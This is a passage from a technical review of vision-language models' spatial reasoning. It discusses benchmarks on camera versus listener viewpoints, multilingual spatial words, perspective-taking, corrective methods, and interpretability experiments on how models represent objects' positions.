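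COMFORT also tests GLaMM, a model trained for localization by marking the pixels that belong to each phrase. GLaMM was almost always right about which objects were present, but on the objects with fronts, its accuracy from the camera's viewpoint was 47.2 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that learning to find objects does not automatically teach a model how they relate to each other.

This accuracy is exactly what a model gets by always answering "yes". GLaMM's error was 23.3, lower than GPT-4o's 28.1, so its probabilities followed the ball's position, and its main problem was a strong bias toward "yes". Measuring what localization training adds would require comparing GLaMM with a version trained without it. COMFORT supports only the weaker conclusion that a model can localize objects accurately and still answer questions about relations poorly.

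### Spatial conventions in other languages

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 109 languages, using machine translations of the question that specifies no viewpoint and only the four pictures in which the ball is exactly in front, behind, left or right. In nearly every language, its answers favored the camera's view with English axes. A multilingual model that had learned how each language describes space would instead change its frame of reference with the language.

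| Language of the question | Reflected | Rotated | Translated | Version that speakers prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 57.3 | 53.7 | Reflected |
| Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 | Rotated |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | Translated |

The numbers are GPT-4o's errors in the camera's frame of reference. The reflected version has the lowest error in all three languages. Lee and colleagues suspect that English conventions spread to other languages because developers train multilingual models largely on machine-translated captions. A Hausa caption translated from English keeps the English convention for which side is the front.

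The comparison with speakers is indirect because it relies on earlier linguistic research into their preferences, and no Tamil or Hausa speakers judged these pictures. The pictured objects also had fronts of their own, so speakers might have used the intrinsic frame. Hausa speakers can understand "in front" in the English way too, though they use it that way less often.

Languages also differ in how they divide up distance. English has "this" and "that", while Japanese has *kono* for things near the speaker, *sono* for things near the listener or at a middle distance, and *ano* for things far from both. *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models in Japanese, Korean, English and Chinese. The pictures show a disk with a colored shape on it, placed 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 meters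 away on a long desk. The models had to describe it in a form such as "this red circle". An earlier study had given people the same task at a real table.

Japanese speakers' most common choice changed from *kono* to *sono* to *ano* as the disk moved away. Qwen3-VL-32B chose *kono* most often at every distance, and the other three models chose *sono*. Watanabe and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and language for which they could calculate an average, the model's answers were further from people's answers than a uniform distribution was, in which every word is equally likely. The exceptions were Qwen3-VL-8B in English and Qwen3-VL-32B in Chinese.

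The test used only 60 pictures and one prompt per language. The researchers also left out every answer with the wrong shape or color, which left between 12 and 50 pictures. The desk is otherwise empty, so a model can't tell where a listener would be, which matters for *sono*. The empty scene also makes distance hard to judge, so the models may have failed at judging distance rather than at choosing the word.

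### Seeing from someone else's position

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking. At level 1, a person knows whether someone else can see an object. At level 2, they know how the scene looks from the other person's position, for example that the object is on that person's left. Children usually reach level 1 at about age two and begin to reach level 2 at about four.

*Beyond Recognition* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025) tested both levels with photographs of a LEGO figure and one object. The 144 scenes varied in where the object was, whether the figure faced it and whether the camera was near the surface or overhead. The models answered seven questions about each scene in their own words. The table shows results on the last four questions for four of the nine models.

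| Question | GPT-4o | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the object, if the top of the picture is north? | 98.6% | 95.8% | 89.9% | 97.2% |
| Which compass direction does the figure face? | 72.9% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 46.5% |
| Can the figure see the object? | 87.5% | 59.0% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Where is the object from the figure's perspective? | 59.0% | 39.6% | 35.1% | 37.5% |

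Random answers would score 50 percent on the third question and about 32 percent on the fourth, where only GPT-4o scored far above chance.

The first question uses an absolute frame, in which the edges of the picture stand for compass directions, and the models answered it well. Their main difficulty began when they had to identify the direction the figure faces. Several models favored certain directions regardless of the picture, and GPT-4 Turbo answered only "east" or "south". Neither labeling the compass directions in the picture nor zooming in on the figure removed this bias.

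The last answer follows from the first two. If the object is north of the figure and the figure faces east, the object is on the figure's left. GPT-4o must have answered both of the first two questions correctly in at least about 71 percent of the scenes, but it answered the last one correctly in only 59 percent. Each question came in a separate conversation, so the model could not build on its earlier answers. It apparently had the information it needed for the last answer but did not always combine it. Góral and colleagues likewise conclude that detecting a figure's orientation does not guarantee taking its perspective.

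In 39 of the 144 scenes, Claude 3 Sonnet objected that a toy figure can't really see, an error unrelated to space.

A larger test produced clearer evidence that models keep to the camera's view. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, compared 43 models on 51 kinds of tasks that involve turning objects or changing the viewpoint. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

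$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

A kappa of 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A negative value means that the model did worse than guessing.

| Task | InternVL3-38B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right in a single picture | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Which way a person turned, from the viewer's perspective | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
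| Which way a person turned, from their own perspective | −0.47 | −0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Which object looks closer from behind the scene | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Which object looks further left from the side | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| The same, with the original arrangement given in words | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Choosing the picture taken from a new position | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

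The second and third tasks use the same pairs of photographs, and only the perspective in the question differs. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly about 97 percent of the time from the viewer's perspective and 17 percent from the person's. A model that guessed would have been right half the time, so Gemini must usually have given the viewer's answer to both questions. This is better evidence of a bias than COMFORT's 50 percent, which could also come from guessing.

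GPT-5 had much less of this bias, with accuracies of about 81 and 78 percent. GPT-4.1 had a kappa of −0.32 from the person's own perspective, so OpenAI's models improved quickly. People were also biased, but in the opposite direction. They were right about 80 percent of the time from the person's own perspective and 62 percent of the time from the viewer's.

When one object is behind another, the view from behind the scene is easy to work out because the nearer object becomes the farther one, so a model can answer by reversing their order. For a view from the side, the model has to convert depth into left and right. Seen from the left of the scene, for example, the object that was farther from the camera is on the left. The best models were almost perfect on views from behind but remained far below people on views from the side.

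Part of the difficulty remains when a model doesn't need the picture. In the sixth task, the question states which object was closer and which was farther, yet GPT-5's kappa rose only from 0.38 to 0.53. Written reasoning helped some small models. With it, Cosmos-Reason1-7B's kappa on views from behind rose from 0 to 0.60 when the question stated the arrangement, and from −0.35 to 0.30 when it did not.

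GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both date from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

### Turning around in a described room

A test without pictures can measure how well a model tracks changes of viewpoint separately from how well it interprets images. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes rooms in text. For example, someone sees a plant, turns 90 degrees to the right and sees a trash can, then turns 90 degrees to the left. The model should answer that they now see the plant. If the last turn leaves them facing a direction they have not seen, the right answer is "unknown". The test has 19,591 such questions, each with two to five turns, and people answered all of them correctly.

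| Model | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, text only | 72.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59.8% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 41.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, text only | 53.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.9% | 86.3% |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the models do poorly, but Qwen3-VL-32B came close to perfect when it could reason in writing, scoring 97.9 percent after two turns and still 95.8 percent after five.

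Some low scores may overstate a model's understanding. If every turn in the test is equally likely, "unknown" is the right answer to about 48, 38, 31 and 25 percent of the questions with two, three, four and five turns, respectively. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 53, 40, 33 and 26 percent, so it may have done little more than answer "unknown" most of the time.

The researchers also conclude that training on images helps models reason about space in text, because vision-language models consistently did better than text-only ones. The vision-language model did better in most of the pairs they tested, but Qwen2.5-32B beat its vision-language counterpart by 13 points. Even where the vision-language model did better, the two models may differ in more than their exposure to images. For example, Qwen3-VL is a later model than Qwen3 and also had further training on text.

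To see where the errors arise, Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on several models. The probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99 percent accuracy at most layers, as expected, since the text states both. They were less accurate for which way the person faced after the turn. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this information built up over the first 20 layers and faded in the last eight.

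The experimenters then reversed the direction of the last turn and copied the output of one attention head at a time from this changed run into the original run. Only a few heads, mostly in the last eight layers, had much effect on the answer. One attended to all the possible answers, and others attended to the answer the model gave. Another attended to the word "unknown", and removing that head lowered the share of "unknown" answers from 66 to 41 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model works out roughly which way the person faces but often fails to connect that direction with the object seen there.

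Training only the 32 most influential heads raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 48.7 to 78.7 percent, and its score on BBH, a set of general reasoning tasks, fell only from 49.2 to 48.4. Training the whole model raised accuracy to 96.3 percent but lowered the BBH score to 35.8. Accuracy on pictures improved only slightly, from 44.8 to 48.4 percent on SpinBench.

### Teaching the model or doing the geometry for it

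Developers can reduce the bias toward the camera's view by training the model to change viewpoints or by having other programs do the geometry and give the model the result.

Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, took the first approach. They trained LLaVA-1.5-13B to write "perspective tokens" before answering. One kind records the positions of a person's shoulders and hips and the direction the body faces. The other records the bounding boxes and orientations of objects, so it also works for animals and chairs. The model first learned to produce the tokens, then to reason with them, and finally to answer directly.

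On a test with a human figure at different angles, the original model got every question right when the figure's view matched the camera's and every question wrong when left and right were reversed. It got all the reversed questions right with body tokens and 80 percent of them right with object tokens. The scores come in steps of ten points, so the test probably had only about ten questions of each type.

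On everyday photographs, the body tokens raised overall accuracy from 31 to 78 percent. Accuracy on reversed views rose from 14 to about 85 percent, but accuracy on matching views fell from 83 to 58 percent, apparently because the model had learned to reverse left and right too often.

Leonard and Murray argue that a model needs dedicated tokens to overcome the bias fully. They compared a version of the model that uses these tokens with one trained to write the same information in ordinary words. The tokens did better on the controlled tests, but words did better than body tokens on the everyday photographs and about as well as object tokens on 3DSRBench, a set of questions about real scenes (62 and 61 percent, up from 40). The information seems to matter more than its format.

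Lee, Je and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation*, left the model unchanged. In their method, Abstract Perspective Change, the model first lists the objects that matter for the question. Other programs find these objects in the picture and estimate their distances and orientations. The method then computes where everything is from the new viewpoint:

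$$\mathbf{p}'=R^{\top}(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{o})$$

Here **p** is an object's position, **o** is the new observer's position, and the columns of R are the observer's directions. In the scene with the car, the listener is at (5, 0), with west ahead and north to the right. The first ball is at (−5, 2) relative to the listener, or five meters ahead and two meters to the right. The car is five meters straight ahead, so the ball is to the right of the car from the listener's viewpoint.

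The model receives the result either as a list of coordinates or as a simple picture with a colored cube for each object. The camera has in effect moved to the new position, so the model can answer from the camera's view, which it does well. Lee, Je and colleagues report that this method outperformed models trained specifically for spatial questions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Perceiver*, also leave the model unchanged. Their method can combine several photographs of a scene, but it gives the model only coordinates and sizes, written as text. They left out the images because these seemed not to help with other viewpoints. When they removed the images from a set of spatial questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 14.8 points on questions from the camera's view but rose by 1.1 points on questions from other views.

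| Model | Other viewpoints, alone | Other viewpoints, with Allocentric Perceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.9% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35.9% | 46.7% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 39.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.1% | not tested |

The gains of 8 to 11 points are consistent, but the best result is only 17 points above chance. The formula makes no errors, so the remaining mistakes must come from other steps. The programs may wrongly estimate a position or the direction someone faces, or the model may misread the question or the coordinates. Putting the picture back changed the average by only about 1.5 points, so leaving it out is not the main cause of the mistakes.

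| Remedy | Does it change the model? | What works out the new viewpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective tokens | Yes, through further training | The model, with the help of tokens it writes |
| Abstract Perspective Change | No | Other programs and a formula |
| Allocentric Perceiver | No | Other programs and a formula |

To judge whether the model's own words are grounded, we need to know which part of the system does the geometry, though this may not matter for a robot that has to hand over the right cup. With the two outside methods, a correct "left" shows that the whole system has tied the word to the scene, but the model itself only has to map a negative number to "left". With perspective tokens, the model does the geometry itself, so success is better evidence about the model, at least for the kinds of scenes in its training.

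All three methods work only if it is clear whose viewpoint the question is about, and speakers often don't say. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) address this in *AlloEgo-VLM* with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while the original model stays fixed. They trained it on about 4,000 answers that describe each scene from both the camera's viewpoint and the object's. A separate classifier switches the adapter on for spatial questions. If asked where a ball is, the model should answer that it is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint and on the left from the car's. A person could also ask which viewpoint the speaker meant.

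## Experiments inside the network on how objects' positions are represented

To say that a cup is left of a plate from the camera's view, a model needs some internal record of where the two objects are. Several groups have edited the internal vectors of open models to find out which vectors carry this information and whether the model's answer depends on them. Two accounts appeared in early 2026. In one, the vector for an object's name in the question carries the object's position. In the other, the visual tokens carry it, including those that show only background.

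### Swapping vectors between a photograph and its mirror image

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang and colleagues ran models twice with the same question, once on a photograph and once on its mirror image. At a chosen layer of the first run, they overwrote some of the vectors with those from the mirrored run and let the model continue. With P as the score the model gives to the correct answer, the effect of the swap is

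$$\text{belief shift}=\frac{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{swapped}}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

This is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the model responds as it does to the mirrored photograph.

Swapping all the visual tokens had a strong effect in the early layers and little effect later, while swapping all the text tokens did the opposite. Much of this follows from the design of the models. Before the first layer, the words of the question have the same vectors in both runs, so only the visual tokens can make a difference. After the last layer, the model produces its answer from a text token. Swapping only the tokens that name the two objects was more informative. It changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers and had little effect elsewhere, so information about position apparently passes through these tokens on its way from the image to the answer.

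As a control, the researchers changed the colors in the photograph instead of mirroring it, and the shifts became erratic. This is unsurprising because new colors barely affect a left-right answer, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. In a more useful follow-up experiment, two pictures showed the same objects in the same places but with their colors exchanged, and the question was about color. Swapping the vector for "backpack" had no effect, but swapping the vectors for the color words changed the answer in the middle layers. The vector for a color word therefore also seems to encode where that color appears.

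### Extracting a spatial ID

Kang and colleagues propose that the vector for "cup" is roughly a sum of two parts, one that identifies the cup and one that depends on where it is. Averaging can separate them. The researchers placed 55 computer-rendered objects in the cells of a four-by-four grid on random backgrounds and recorded the vector φ(o; i, j) for the name of object o when it was in column i and row j. They subtracted the object's average over all 16 cells and then averaged the remainders over N objects:

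$$\Delta(i,j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\varphi(o_n;i,j)-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i',j'}\varphi(o_n;i',j')\Big]$$

Suppose there are only two cells and each vector has two numbers. "Cup" has the vector (5, 1) when the cup is on the left and (5, 3) when it is on the right. Subtracting the average, (5, 2), leaves remainders of (0, −1) for the left and (0, 1) for the right. If "plate" has the vectors (2, 4) and (2, 6), it leaves the same remainders, even though its vectors are different from those of "cup". Kang and colleagues call these shared remainders spatial IDs.

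Researchers extracted spatial IDs, vectors that represent an object's position, from 11 models. In the middle layers, the 16 IDs formed an approximate grid, and the vector for the word "left" was closer to the IDs from the left side of the image. The IDs also appeared when the question was only whether an object was in the image, so the models represent positions even when the question isn't about position. In some models the horizontal and vertical axes were highly correlated, which suggests that these models don't fully separate the two directions.

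To test whether the IDs influence answers, the researchers added the ID for one side to an object's name and subtracted the ID for the opposite side. For the median model, this reversed 64.4 percent of the answers on COCO-spatial, compared with 29.5 percent for random vectors of the same length.

However, the edits were very large, with each ID five times as long as the word's own vector. The researchers say that subtracting the opposite ID limits the total length, but opposite IDs point in roughly opposite directions, so subtracting one usually makes the change larger. They also reported results from the three layers where steering worked best in each model and used the same layers for the random vectors, which probably exaggerates the advantage of the IDs. The 64 percent result shows that a large edit in the correct direction can reverse an answer, but it doesn't measure how much the model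 normally relies on that direction.

The effect is at least specific. In LLaVA, horizontal IDs did not affect answers about "above" and "below", and vertical IDs did not affect answers about "left" and "right". *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) ran similar tests at object words in ten models. Adding a perpendicular direction, or adding the correct direction to an unrelated word, changed its measure of altered answers by at most 0.03, about a tenth of the main effect.

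Kang and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on such large edits. When LLaVA-1.5-7B and an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model answered wrongly, their spatial IDs tended to be wrong too, so many of the errors arose before the models compared the two positions. The researchers also trained a small Qwen2 model on artificial pictures and rewarded it for forming correct IDs. It reached 91 percent on COCO-spatial, while a version trained without the extra reward reached 85 percent after the same number of training steps.

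### Height and depth in LLaVA

The grid of spatial IDs has two dimensions, so it is unclear how a model represents "in front" and "behind". Kang and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5-7B with IDs from different heights in the picture. The IDs that made "above" more likely also made "in front" more likely, and made "below" and "behind" less likely. The researchers suggest that the model has to answer questions about depth from a flat map.

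The direction of this link is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, the vectors for "above" and "behind" overlap on the map, but the figure's caption pairs "above" with "front". Distant objects usually appear higher in a photograph, so a model that paired "above" with "behind" would be using a cue that often works, whereas pairing "above" with "in front" would reverse that cue.

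Other models may also have information about depth that they fail to use. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which a linear probe could recover the depth order of two objects from their visual tokens even when the model's answer followed a misleading cue. LLaVA's results therefore show that its words for depth depend on height, but not that vision-language models in general lack a representation of depth.

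### Layout information in the background

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* examines an earlier stage, the visual tokens. Its simplest pictures show three colored squares in a row or column, and the model must name the color of the square on a given side of the middle one. The experimenters trained linear probes to tell left, middle and right apart from the squares' visual tokens, taken just after the projector, and the probes were almost always correct. On the empty background, the probes also labeled the tokens above and below the left square as "left", so their labels formed vertical strips.

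Such strips might mean only that each token encodes its own column number. In Gemma-3-4B, whose encoder adds a position vector to every patch, the strips are present before attention moves any information between patches. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which uses only rotary position embeddings, they form over the first five to ten layers of the encoder.

A further test separated a square's location in the image from its place in the row. The experimenters shifted the row so that the same spot held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in the other. A probe trained on both layouts could tell these two cases apart, which it could not have done from the column number alone. But probes trained on one layout did poorly on the other. The encoder's vectors evidently contain information about both a square's location and its place in the row. This test covered only the squares' tokens, so it doesn't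 show how much information the background tokens contain about the order of the objects.

To test whether the backbone uses the strips, the experimenters swapped them between pictures. Suppose the squares are red, green and blue from left to right in one picture, and blue, green and red in another. The first picture's left strip is replaced with the second's right strip, and its right strip with the second's left strip. The red square is still on the left in the token sequence, but its tokens now come from a picture in which it was on the right. When asked for the color of the square to the left of the green one, Qwen2-VL-7B changed its answer from red to blue, so it used the position information inside the tokens instead of their order in the sequence.

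Exchanging only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer, so the background contributes. But the experiment does not show how much of the background the model needs, because the two swaps differ greatly in size. The strips are 4 tokens wide on a 12-by-12 grid. If they run the full height of the picture, swapping them replaces 96 of the 144 tokens, while swapping only the squares replaces 8.

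### The backbone's own record of order

The experimenters next removed the layout information to test how well the backbone performed without it. They replaced each square's tokens with tokens from a picture of a single, centered square of the same color, and the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. They did the same with colored shapes and pictures of objects. The table shows accuracy before and after the change. Guessing would give 33 percent.

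| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

The Qwen2-VL and Gemma models lost much of their accuracy but usually stayed above chance. Under these conditions, exchanging only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 of the backbone did change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer. By those layers, the backbone had its own representation of the order, which the paper therefore describes as a backup for the encoder's dominant signal.

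For Gemma, the backup may be weaker than it looks, because the encoder adds position vectors even to an empty picture. The replacement background therefore still contained information about each column's position, which the backbone may have used.

Pixtral doesn't fit the general conclusion. Exchanging strips changed its answers only in layers 8 to 17, where its backbone builds its own record, so the backbone seems to work out the order largely by itself. The paper suggests that this explains Pixtral's low accuracy on the squares. But on two-choice questions about COCO photographs, Pixtral got 90 percent right, compared with 53 percent for Gemma and 60 percent for Qwen2-VL-2B, when a question counted as right only if the model answered it correctly with the options in both orders. A model that depends on its backbone for spatial order can evidently do well, and Pixtral's trouble with the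 squares may have another cause, such as the instruction to reply with a single token.

The experimenters also tried to correct errors on COCO photographs by adding the probes' directions to all the visual tokens. When they chose the best strength separately for each question, they corrected 40 percent of Gemma's errors and 55 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10 and 13 percent for random directions. These figures are upper limits, since a user wouldn't know which strength gives the right answer. When they used a single strength chosen on other questions, they corrected 10 of 31 left-right errors for Qwen2-VL-2B (random directions corrected 5) and 9 of 41 for Gemma (random directions corrected 7). Gemma's gain over random directions is too small to mean much.

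It is also unclear why the method works. In the paper's formula, it adds the same vector to every token, which can't indicate which object is on the left. Directions for left and right even corrected a third of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors about above and below. The method may therefore make the model more sensitive to order in general.

### From the image to the object's name

The two accounts mostly describe different steps, though they seem to conflict because one locates positions in the backbone's text tokens and the other describes the backbone's mechanism as secondary. That secondary mechanism is the record of order that the backbone builds on the visual tokens. Spatial IDs are on the text tokens that name the objects, and their information can still come from the encoder. Kang and colleagues describe an ID as position information that attention copies from an object's patch to its name.

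In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) tested how position information travels from the image to the answer in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. They made pairs of scenes in which two objects swap places, then copied vectors from the model's run on one scene into its run on the other. The visual tokens influenced the answer most in the early and middle layers, the objects' names in the middle layers, and the last token before the answer in the late layers. Replacing the visual tokens also changed the position information at the objects' names, as expected if the information travels from the visual tokens to the names. The table shows how often replacing the vectors reversed the answer, averaged over all layers.

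| Visual tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
| Only the objects and their strips | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |

The difference between the rows supports the view that layout information is spread widely over the image. In Kang and colleagues' simplified derivation, however, the object's name draws mainly on the object's own patch. This still conflicts with the other two studies, which found that the objects' tokens have limited influence by themselves.

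To answer a question about two objects' relative position, a model must know which object the question is about as well as where both objects are. "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the plate left of the cup?" have opposite answers for the same photograph, but the visual tokens are identical in both cases because they come before the question in the sequence. Song and colleagues found a separate direction, at the names of the objects, that marks which one the question is about and which one serves as the reference. Steering along this direction improved accuracy on natural photographs in most settings. Results from LLaVA-1.6 show why models need this information. It answered 88.9 percent of the questions about What's Up photographs correctly, but got both versions right only 81.0 percent of the time when the two objects swapped roles.

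### Mirroring only the position code

A real mirror image changes the pixels, the encoder's position code and the order of the visual tokens all at once. Cui and colleagues changed these separately. To mirror only the encoder's position code, they left every pixel in place and renumbered the columns. In a grid of W columns, column w becomes

$$w'=W-1-w$$

With 24 columns, a cup in column 5 gets the code for column 18, and a plate in column 14 gets the code for column 9. The cup is still on the left in the photograph, but the encoder processes it as if it were on the right.

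On left-right questions from a benchmark of everyday photographs, this intervention gave the same answer as mirroring the photograph itself 84 to 93 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B. Mirroring the position numbers in the backbone changed at most 2.8 percent of the answers that had been right for both the original and the mirrored photograph. Mirroring the order of the visual tokens also had little effect. The backbone test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because the model's design makes it respond only slightly to the backbone's position numbers.

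These results support the view that the encoder supplies most of the left-right information, but the high reversal rates may overstate the effect because, with only two possible answers, anything that disrupts the model can turn "left" into "right". Shifting the position code by half the picture's width also reversed most answers. Cui and colleagues therefore shuffled the columns at random and checked whether each shuffle had reversed the order of the two objects. The share of answers that changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the shuffle reversed the order than when the shuffle preserved it. So the model responds to the objects' order in the position code, but the disturbance itself also changes some answers.

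### Answering without the object's tokens

If layout information is spread over the whole image, a model may not need the tokens that show the object. Xiwei Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the replaced region in the test from *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, which replaces an object's visual tokens with an average vector. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The target is the object whose position the question asks about, and the reference is the object the target is compared with.

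| Tokens replaced | Box around the target | Box around the reference | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target, without its outer edge | 84.6% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
| Target and a margin of one token | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Reference and a margin of one token | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% |

Replacing the target's tokens lowered the score for its box by 64.9 points, but the score for the relation by only 1.3. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered the relation score by 0.7 points, so part of the 1.3-point drop may be unrelated to the object. Liu and colleagues conclude that a coarse layout is enough for judging relations.

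The experiment may not have removed the target's position, though. The photographs show two objects against a nearly empty background, and the average vector fills a region with the shape of the missing object. If the question mentions a cup and a plate and the plate is still visible, the model can infer that the filled region is the cup. Removing the reference instead can also leave enough information to answer. In many What's Up photographs, the reference is in the middle and the target is beside it, so a cup on the left side of the picture is probably left of the missing object.

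Another problem is that the encoder mixes information among the patches before the replacement happens, so tokens around the cup may still indicate where it is. The larger masks support this explanation, since replacing a margin of one token around the target raised the loss on the relation from 1.3 to 6.4 points. A random replacement of the same size caused a loss of only 1.6 points.

When Liu and colleagues blocked attention from all the text tokens to the objects' visual tokens in every layer, both localization and accuracy on the relation fell substantially. This should have done little harm if the surrounding tokens held everything the model needed. The average vectors in the replacement test may have helped by marking a location that the text tokens could still attend to. But the two tests aren't exactly comparable, because the attention block may have covered both objects at once.

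The localization score also makes the contrast look sharper. It averages the shares of boxes whose overlap with the correct box (IoU) exceeds 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so a box in the right part of the picture can fail all three thresholds if it is too small. The drop to 19.6 percent therefore shows that Qwen lost the object's outline, but it may still have represented which side the object was on.

LLaVA-1.5-7B provides no evidence either way, because its accuracy on the relation was at chance from the start. LLaVA-1.5-13B is somewhat more informative, though the strong evidence still comes from one other model. When the reference was replaced, LLaVA-1.5-13B's localization of that object fell from 39.0 to 2.3 percent, while its accuracy on the relation changed only from 40.2 to 39.4 percent.

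### How a model draws a box

Drawing a box seems to depend on the tokens in a different way. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, copied an object's tokens at random into the area around it. The boxes drawn by LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B grew by about as much as the area the tokens covered. The researchers call this containerization, meaning that the model draws a box around the region containing the object's tokens, however they are arranged.

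They then shuffled tokens to see how much the arrangement matters. The table shows localization accuracy.

| Tokens shuffled | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Within the object | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Across the whole image | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

LLaVA's results fit the account well. InternVL lost almost half its accuracy when the tokens changed places within the object. The researchers describe this drop as slight, but it is large enough to show that the tokens' arrangement clearly matters in InternVL.

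Shuffling all of an image's tokens almost completely destroyed localization. If the models had got an object's position from the content of its tokens, they could still have drawn the original box, so they apparently rely on where the tokens are in the sequence. For left-right questions, however, Cui and colleagues found that mirroring the token order made little difference in the models they tested, which included InternVL3. Boxes and spatial words may therefore draw on different sources of position information. This would support the separation that Liu and colleagues propose, independently of their replacement test. But the two studies used different models and changed the order in different ways, so confirming it would require running both tests on the same models.

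The same difference may explain a disagreement about the encoder. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained probes to recover the exact row and column of every token. The probes did poorly at the end of the encoder but much better in the backbone, with a peak between layers 7 and 13. They conclude that the backbone reconstructs positions rather than relying on the encoder's. The probes in *Dual Mechanisms* only had to tell left, middle and right apart on simple pictures. An encoder can lose exact coordinates and still preserve which side an object is on, which is enough to answer most questions about "left" and "right".

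### Attention heads for boxes and for relations

Both localization studies also used activation patching, on pictures with and without the object, to find the attention heads that carry the relevant information. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found the most influential heads for drawing boxes in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL. Removing the heads that mattered most for naming objects also made the boxes much worse, which suggests that a model identifies an object before it outlines it. These heads resemble the aggregate heads that connect a word with its referent during training, but here the experimenters identified them by their effect on the answer.

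Liu and colleagues compared the heads for drawing boxes with those for judging relations. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two tasks shared two of their ten most influential heads and three of their top fifty. They interpret this as evidence of largely separate pathways. Two random sets of ten from the backbone's 784 heads would share 0.1 heads on average, so the strongest heads overlap more than chance predicts. Two random sets of fifty would share about three, the same overlap that the study found. Since most heads had almost no measurable effect, much of the ranking below the top may be noise.

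Removing the heads selected for relations reduced relation accuracy the most, but removing those selected for boxes also reduced it sharply. The two tasks must therefore share some heads, even if each also has heads of its own.

### Does merging visual tokens destroy spatial information?

Many models merge neighboring visual tokens before passing them to the backbone, which could discard spatial detail. *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?* (Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma, 2026) reports such a loss in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The researchers first asked six models about generated indoor scenes. The models were right 53 to 97 percent of the time when planning swaps of visible objects, but only 6 to 45 percent of the time on questions about what one object hides, such as which objects would come fully into view if it were removed.

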